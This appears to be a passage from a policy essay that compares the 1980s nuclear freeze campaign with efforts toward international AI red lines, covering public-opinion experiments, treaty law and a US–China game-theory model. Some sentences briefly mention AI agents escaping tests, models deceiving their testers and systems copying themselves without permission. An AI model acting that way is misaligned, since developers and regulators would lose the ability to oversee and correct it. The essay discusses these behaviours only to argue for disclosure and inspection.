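Europe had its own mass movement against the "Euromissiles", American cruise and Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to deploy from late 1983 in response to Soviet SS-20s. Its supporters often wanted their own governments to disarm first. The Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009) reproduces a pamphlet in which the British historian E. P. Thompson wrote that each national movement's demands on its own state "will be unilateral".

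That made the Europeans awkward allies for Americans whose main argument for the freeze was that it would be mutual. Even a sympathetic group of American scientists titled a 1981 report *European Disarmament Movement Really Wants Unilateral Disarmament* (Federation of American Scientists, 1981). TIME's *Disarming Threat to Stability* described Soviet leaders exploiting the European protests for propaganda. European activists complained that the freeze campaign gave too little attention to the Euromissiles.

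The two movements cooperated anyway. Their organisers attended each other's meetings from the summer of 1981, and a large American delegation joined a march of 400,000 people in Amsterdam that November, as a European organiser recalls in Sojourners' *The European Missile Crisis*.

American freeze organisers probably gained more than they lost from their association with the European protests. It made it easier for Reagan to portray them as naive or pro-Soviet, but polls show no resulting fall in support for a mutual freeze. The protests also frightened allied governments, which pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. American organisers could benefit from that pressure without adopting the Europeans' demands.

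### The dispute over the campaign's effect

Wittner gives the movement much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, weeks after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In a speech on 9 May, he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. Santese finds from White House records that Reagan gave the speech partly to regain control of the debate at home, and that he offered talks before completing the military build-up he had wanted to finish first.

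Wittner's case also rests on money. McFarlane explained that the administration needed a credible arms control policy to win enough political support to get funds from Congress. Congress eventually paid for only 50 MX missiles. Wittner compares this with a proposed 200, which exaggerates the cut, because the plan for 200 dated from Jimmy Carter's presidency and the House was considering 100 by 1983. Halving the programme was still a substantial restraint. The freeze campaign was not the only reason for it, since the MX was also extremely expensive and early plans for basing it would have covered thousands of square miles of Utah and Nevada.

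Sceptics point out that Reagan never accepted what the campaign asked for. Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, notes that Reagan's administration deployed hundreds of missiles in Europe and then traded them away. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles instead of freezing it. In Griffith's view, Reagan signed it for strategic reasons, to remove Soviet missiles that threatened Western forces and to secure on-site inspections. Even NuclearBan.US, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, says American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984.

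The timing supports those who doubt the freeze campaign's influence on the treaty. In November 1981, when Reagan first offered to cancel the Euromissiles if the Soviets removed theirs, officials were worried about European protesters and had hardly noticed the American campaign. Allied governments had been asking for talks, and Reagan linked the early push for negotiations to opinion in West Germany and elsewhere (History News Network).

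Pressure on Reagan alone could not produce an agreement either. The Soviet Union broke off arms talks when the Euromissiles arrived in late 1983 and resumed its own deployments, according to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*. Progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In February 1987 he agreed to negotiate on the European missiles separately from missile defence, which made the treaty possible.

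Freeman argues that activists influenced that decision too. In *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman* (Johnson, 2024), she says Gorbachev credited his conversations with them at a Moscow forum that month. She also argues that Reagan and Gorbachev listened because both already wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. This helps explain how protesters could influence a hostile president, but it also weakens the case that they were necessary. In a favourable review of Freeman's book, Thangam describes its evidence as ranging from "solid to more circumstantial".

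The strongest evidence of the campaign's influence concerns the timing of Reagan's offer of talks, his language and the political risk of supporting new missiles. The evidence that it influenced the INF Treaty is much weaker, as European politics and Gorbachev mattered more. Wittner's claim that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s goes too far, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing and deploying weapons for years after the campaign asked them to stop.

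### What made a mutual limit easy to campaign for

Forsberg's demand fitted into one sentence, so a town meeting could vote on it and a pollster could ask about it, whereas campaigners for AI red lines have offered governments ten examples to choose from. But the demand's simplicity also let members of Congress endorse it and still fund the MX missile. Harold Willens, a millionaire who financed much of the California campaign, kept it from calling for military money to be moved to civilian needs, which Forsberg supported.

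The freeze required agreement with only one rival, the Soviet Union. It had an arsenal similar in size to the American one and a long record of negotiating with Washington, so voters could easily picture the bargain. The Arms Control Association (2025) published a renewed call for a freeze, addressed to the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states. Their arsenals vary greatly in size, so even if some states consider a halt equal, others may think it would leave them permanently inferior.

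Missiles, bombers and submarines were also easy to count. Americans could compare the US and Soviet arsenals, and a new missile would be an obvious breach of a freeze. The campaign had more trouble opposing the Strategic Defense Initiative, partly because the initiative was a research project with nothing yet to count.

Finally, both countries already had ways to check on each other. Satellites could photograph missile silos and shipyards, and seismic stations could detect most underground tests. Forsberg argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than the arms agreements of the 1970s, which allowed some new weapons and restricted others. Critics worried that the Soviets would cheat, especially in factories, where satellites could see less. The Texas Observer (1982) answered that American intelligence on Soviet military production was already very detailed. People still disagreed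 about whether it was detailed enough, but the campaigners could propose a freeze without first inventing a way to monitor it.

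## What an international rule can add to an American campaign

An international rule on AI could help American advocates win over voters, hold their government to a promise, or answer the objection that American restraint would hand the lead to China. It could also give judges law to apply. No AI treaty exists to test these hopes, but treaties on other subjects, such as torture, refugees and climate, provide some evidence.

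### Telling voters that a policy is illegal

Researchers use survey experiments to measure whether international law changes people's opinions. They describe a policy to all respondents, tell a randomly chosen group that the policy breaks international law, and compare that group's answers with everyone else's. Random selection makes the groups similar in other respects, so the message is the likely cause of any sizeable difference.

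Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, asked Americans about a hypothetical case where officials wanted to torture enemy combatants for information. Chilton (2014) asked about solitary confinement, where American prisons may hold people alone for up to 23 hours a day. Kreps and Wallace (2016), in *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes*, asked about attacks on suspected terrorists abroad. Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019), in *Rulers or Rules?*, asked about government-supported restrictions on refugees. The sample sizes and effects below come from Chilton and Linos's review of this research in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*.

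| Experiment | Americans surveyed | Message that some of them received | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 2,817 | Torture would violate international law | Support for torture fell 6 points |
| Chilton | 1,859 | Solitary confinement violates human rights treaties that the United States has signed | Support for reform rose 4 per cent |
| Kreps and Wallace | 2,394 | The UN or a human rights group says drone strikes break international law | Support for strikes fell 6 to 8 points |
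| Strezhnev and colleagues | 1,020 | The restrictions on refugees break international law | Support for the restrictions fell 9 points |

Chilton's figure is not quite comparable with the others because it measures a change in average support, not the share of people who changed sides. Average support for reform rose from 4.13 to 4.34 on a six-point scale, which is about 4 per cent of the scale's range.

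Chilton's experiment is useful mainly because it separates the effect of the treaty from that of the moral argument. A third group read that solitary confinement violates prisoners' human rights, with no mention of a treaty, and its average was also 4.13. The treaty therefore persuaded people when a general appeal to rights did not. It moved Republicans more than Democrats (0.43 points versus 0.17), perhaps because Democrats already favoured reform. But moral arguments do work on some subjects. *It's Not the Economy*, a survey of 1,297 Americans, found that a moral argument increased support for admitting refugees.

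An American group can deliver the legal message as effectively as a foreign one. In the drone experiment, criticism from Human Rights Watch, which is based in New York, had about the same effect as criticism from the UN. According to OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, the critics' legal arguments had twice the effect of their claims that the strikes were militarily ineffective. Statements by the Joint Chiefs of Staff in favour of the strikes made little difference.

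A president's opposition might not cancel the effect either. Strezhnev and colleagues told some people that their country's leaders endorsed the restrictions on refugees, and found no evidence that this weakened the legal message. But Republicans who heard of the president's endorsement became more likely to believe that the restrictions were legal. A president who says that an AI policy breaks no rule may persuade supporters that this is true, even if their view of the policy stays the same.

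The wording and status of a rule also matter. In a larger survey of 6,101 Americans, Wallace found that a precisely worded agreement reduced support for torture by 8 points, so a vague red line would probably persuade fewer people than an exact one. Even a nonbinding rule can have an effect. Chilton and Linos report that UN recommendations raised support for universal health insurance by 24 points and for paid maternity leave by 27, more than recommendations from American experts did.

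Not every American experiment found an effect. When Chilton and Mila Versteeg ran a torture survey with 2,159 people, the legal message moved opinion by only 2 points, which could have been chance. Many of those people probably already knew that torture was illegal. A legal message might have more effect on opinion about AI, since few voters have heard of any international rule on it. In another experiment, on trade, people with firm views hardly changed their minds, and most Americans don't have firm views on how to regulate AI.

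A shift of 6 or 8 points matters most when opinion is evenly divided, and opinion on AI seldom is. About 80 per cent of Americans already favour safety rules, so a treaty could add little. A temporary ban on more powerful AI had only 21 per cent support when the alternative was guardrails, and eight more points would leave it far short of a majority. Advocates mostly lack voters who care enough about AI to change their vote, and no experiment in the table measured whether people cared that much. Chilton and Linos warn, of the research as a whole, that politicians may ignore a change of opinion on a subject voters consider unimportant.

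### When foreigners do the criticising

A voter may accept that a policy is illegal and still resent hearing it from another country. In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) argues that condemnation by outsiders tends to provoke anger and resistance, especially when it seems to attack a society's own practices.

Experiments in other countries support this. In one that Chilton and Linos describe, with 1,292 people in Turkey, support for taking more refugees was 6 points lower among those told that international law required it. In Kyrgyzstan, approval of an International Criminal Court investigation was 10 points lower when its target was Kyrgyzstan itself. An experiment on the treatment of protesters made Indians more critical of a government that broke human rights law, but Israelis less critical. Nationalist politicians in these places had already made international law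 a subject of domestic conflict.

The best American evidence concerns the Paris Agreement on climate change. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25 per cent. One group read that the country then did nothing, another that it cut emissions by 5 per cent, and a third that it cut them by the full 25 per cent. Half of each group also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

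| What the United States did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism had a large effect only when the government had kept part of its promise. Without criticism, moving from partial to full compliance would raise the government's approval by 9 points. If foreigners criticised the government only when it fell short, the gain would be 31 points, because partial compliance would become much less popular.

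Foreign criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval of the government by 15 points among Republicans and 24 among Democrats. When foreigners criticised the government even though it had kept its whole promise, Republican approval rose by 5 points. It made little difference whether the critics were American allies.

*Strategies of Contestation* points out that governments respond when accused of breaking a treaty. Tingley and Tomz tested two responses. An apology and a promise to do better cut the damage from 22 points to 8. A defiant reply, that other countries had no right to meddle in American affairs, cut it only to 16, though it worked better with Republicans and independents than with Democrats. President Trump replied in this defiant way when he called international AI control a "globalist scheme." Such replies may also damage the institutions themselves. Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo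 found that angry rhetoric about leaving the World Trade Organization made ordinary Americans and elite policymakers less supportive of the organization.

Foreign critics of American AI policy are in a weaker position than the critics in the climate experiment, because the United States has made almost no promises about AI for them to cite. They could criticise it for refusing to join an agreement, but the experiment did not test that. The domestic campaign would therefore first have to get the United States to sign an agreement that foreign critics could cite.

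### A promise that campaigners can use

Treaties can also change policy by strengthening groups that already want it changed. Sikkink cites the political scientist Thomas Risse's argument that campaigners working across borders must gain access to the target country's political system and contribute to a winning coalition there. A treaty might help such a coalition by putting an issue on the agenda, giving lawyers an argument or attracting more members.

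Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that human rights treaties had the most effect in countries that were partly democratic or changing regimes. People there had a reason to demand more rights and some chance of getting them. Organising was too dangerous in stable dictatorships, and people in stable democracies had less reason to use the treaties because domestic law already protected most of the rights.

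The United States is a stable democracy, so on this evidence a treaty would change little. But Simmons's explanation fits AI less well. No American law stops a company from releasing a model it knows to be dangerous, as long as the company discloses the danger and follows its own framework. An AI treaty could give Americans protection they don't already have. Whether they would use the treaty depends on how much they want that protection, and AI's low salience is a reason to doubt that they want it enough.

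Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply? The Domestic Constituency Mechanism* (2005) explains how a treaty without penalties can still affect an elected government. Some domestic groups gain when the government complies and others lose. The government weighs how many votes each group can deliver and how well each can tell what the government is doing. A treaty can make compliance more likely by giving its supporters better information, for example through regular reports on emissions, because voters can punish a broken promise only if they can detect it.

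AI safety groups lack information that companies have. A company knows when its agent escapes from a test, but outsiders may learn of it only if the company announces it or a prosecutor demands the records. People can notice polluted air, but nobody outside a laboratory can see that a model has deceived its testers. An agreement requiring governments to publish incident counts for each developer would therefore help American campaigners more than a prohibition alone. A confidential reporting system might make the world safer without giving campaigners anything to use in an election or a hearing.

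Dai's theory also applies to the companies that would lose from compliance. They have money for elections and know better than anyone else what a rule would cost them. A treaty reduces neither advantage unless it makes companies disclose more.

Some governments sign agreements without intending to change anything. Chilton and Linos recount how Senegal and Morocco signed investment treaties with the United States in the 1980s but had not ratified them by 1990, because both were waiting for a suitable ceremony. When a senator asked whether a visit from an assistant secretary of state would be enough, an official thought it would. A president could likewise sign an AI red line for publicity, and campaigners would still have to press for changes in domestic policy.

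### The American record on torture

American policy on torture after 2001 shows how limited a ratified treaty's effect can be in the United States. The Senate had approved the UN Convention against Torture, and Congress had made torture abroad a federal crime. President George W. Bush's administration still authorised waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and other brutal interrogation methods. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain was torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death.

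Sikkink returned to the theory of foreign pressure in *The United States and Torture* (2013), treating American torture as a hard case because outsiders had few ways to punish such a powerful government. Most of the pressure that changed the policy came from Americans. In April 2004, journalists published photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and the Justice Department withdrew its advice on torture within months of it leaking. Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war, persuaded Congress to ban cruel treatment of detainees in 2005.

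The Supreme Court then ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. The judges could enforce those protections against the government's military commissions because Congress had required the commissions to follow the law of war. Later that year, Bush moved 14 prisoners out of secret CIA prisons.

The treaties gave senators, military lawyers and judges a standard that both political parties had accepted before the dispute began. That probably made the administration's position harder to defend. But the treaties did not prevent the torture, and federal prosecutors never charged the officials who had authorised it. An AI red line is likely to be weaker than the ban on torture, which had a precise subject and was backed by a criminal statute and centuries of moral argument.

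### What a judge could enforce

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court has limited their practical effect. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. The police had never told him that a treaty gave him the right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President Bush directed state courts to comply.

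Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the treaties obliging the United States to obey the international court were not "self-executing", meaning that American courts could not enforce such a ruling until Congress passed a law requiring it. The president could not make the ruling enforceable on his own. Texas executed Medellín a little over four months later, although the United States had ratified every treaty involved and the president wanted to comply.

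An unratified red line would give a judge much less. If the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in 2027 against AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and an American company then released such a system, anyone who sued would need a right to sue under American law. The resolution would not create that right, because it would only be a recommendation. In 2004 the Supreme Court said much the same of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a General Assembly resolution that almost every government praises. Judges try to interpret unclear statutes consistently with international law, but this helps only when there is an unclear statute and a binding international rule.

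Ratifying a treaty can expand what Congress may do. In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal judges struck it down because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld the new law as a means of fulfilling the treaty.

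AI safety advocates don't much need that power. Congress can already regulate frontier developers because they do business across state lines, but advocates have lacked the votes. A treaty would make the votes harder to find, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate instead of 60 senators. Congress can instead approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, but the campaign would then still have to pass a federal bill. A treaty can't override constitutional rights, so a company could still bring a First Amendment challenge.

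### The danger to state laws

Foreign policy belongs to the federal government, and courts may strike down a state law that appears to set a foreign policy of its own. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, then under a repressive military government. Congress imposed its own, more flexible sanctions three months later. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the Massachusetts law, even though Congress had not said it meant to displace state sanctions. The Court reasoned that the state's rigid rule left the president with less to offer Burma in return for reform.

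*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the state AI laws because it concerned disclosure. California required insurers to publish details of policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Bill Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a voluntary fund. The agreement did not mention state laws, and the Senate had not approved it as a treaty. The Court still struck down California's law, five to four, because it interfered with the president's policy.

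California, New York and Illinois are legally safer because they wrote their AI laws as safety rules for companies that do business in the state. A legislature that wanted to add a red line should do the same. For example, it could ban the release of models that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and present the ban as protection for the state's residents. If the law instead said that the state was joining a UN agreement that Washington has rejected, and lifted the ban if China broke the agreement, it would make it easier for the Justice Department to argue that the state was running its own policy towards China.

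Courts have allowed some cooperation between states and foreign governments. California linked its carbon permit market to Quebec's, and the first Trump administration sued to end the arrangement, but a federal judge rejected its arguments in 2020. The Supreme Court also said in *Medellín* that earlier cases letting presidents settle foreign claims rested on a narrow set of circumstances. A general statement that the president dislikes global AI governance should therefore not be enough to cancel an ordinary safety law, though an actual agreement with another government would be a greater threat to it.

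Success abroad could therefore weaken what advocates have won at home. If the United States ratified a treaty requiring developers to report serious AI incidents within 30 days, and Congress made that the uniform national deadline by law, the 30-day deadline would override New York's 72-hour one and give developers ten times as long to report. Even if the law did not mention the states, a company might argue that the law still overrode New York's deadline because faster reports to the state disrupted an agreed international system.

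Careful drafting can prevent most of this. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members take stricter measures than it requires. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, but it would protect only national governments, so Congress would also have to say in its own legislation that American states may go further. Advocates who want both a treaty and strong state laws need to ask for that provision early, because companies will be asking Congress to bar states from going further.

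### The race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, China will take the lead. The argument is weak against laws that mostly require disclosure, because publishing a safety framework takes very little time away from research. It is much stronger against a pause in training or a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. American voters and legislators cannot impose those limits on China, but an international rule could apply them to both countries.

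Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each result is for the United States, and China's payoffs mirror them.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4 | 0 |
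| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both countries, but a country that restrains alone gets nothing. If China restrains with probability *p*, American restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

If Americans think China is 50 per cent likely to show restraint, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race. At 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they show restraint. Only their confidence in China has changed. Both governments could want the same agreement and still race because neither trusts the other enough. A red line would help here by providing assurance, meaning grounds for believing that the rival will show restraint too.

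Inspections would also reduce the harm to the United States if China cheated. If they exposed the cheating early enough for the United States to catch up, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the necessary probability would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. A large American lead would have a similar effect, because the United States could wait for a while without falling behind.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 5, more than mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which requires *p* to be at least 2, and no probability can exceed 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a government does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will restrain itself.

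A promise is worthless in that second game unless something makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a country that races while the other restrains, and that the penalty, such as losing access to advanced chips, lowers its payoff by 4. The expected penalty is 2, so racing alone is worth 3 again and the threshold returns to 2/3. Inspectors who only gave the restraining country time to catch up would not be enough. Even if that raised the value of restraining alone to 1, racing would still be worth more, at 2 + 3*p* compared with 1 + 3*p*.

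Americans might support such penalties. Chilton and Linos describe an experiment in which support for trade sanctions against a polluting country was 14 points higher if it had broken a treaty. In another experiment, on methods of warfare, legal arguments moved opinion by 12 points, and by 16 if people also heard that the other side had committed to obey the same law.

### Which game officials think they are in

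American officials have described the contest in both ways. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, because China might carry on and end up in control. A reliable agreement could ease that fear of restraining alone. But the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published two months later under the heading "Winning the Race", called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government that wants dominance prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, so an assurance that China would hold back would not persuade it to do the same.

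President Trump's refusal at the UN to rein in AI fits the second game better. But public speeches are imperfect evidence, because a president may talk of dominance to please voters or to bargain. The same administration also agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for AI incidents.

China's view is also uncertain. Its diplomats say they want international cooperation, which is easy for a country to say while it has much less computing power than its rival. Chinese leaders might value restraint because it would stop the American lead from growing. They might equally fear that a limit would make that lead permanent. Reagan objected to the nuclear freeze for the same reason, when he believed the Soviet Union was ahead.

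Part of the disagreement is about AI itself, so two people who agree completely about China could still recommend opposite policies. Someone who expects any race to end with humans losing control would put 0 in every box of the table except mutual restraint. Restraint would then be the better choice if there were any chance that China would also show restraint. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the economic gains enormous would put 5 or more on racing alone, which could make racing the better choice.

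The answer may also differ between red lines. Neither government gains much by letting AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, or by letting models teach terrorists to make a virus, so a simple agreement against either might hold. But a country that secretly broke a ban on self-improving AI might gain a decisive lead. Limits of this kind therefore most need an international agreement, but a promise alone is least adequate for them.

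Inspectors could check some of those limits more easily than others. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether a developer had described its training honestly. That could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but it would reveal much less about a model that improves through better software, or about how a company uses a finished model internally.

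American transparency laws could give China part of the assurance it would need that the United States was complying with a treaty. Chinese officials can already read the safety frameworks that California makes large developers publish, and American journalists and whistleblowers would probably expose some violations. The United States has no comparable sources of information about Chinese laboratories. American negotiators would therefore have to ask for more inspection than China needs, and Chinese leaders may regard the inspections as spying.
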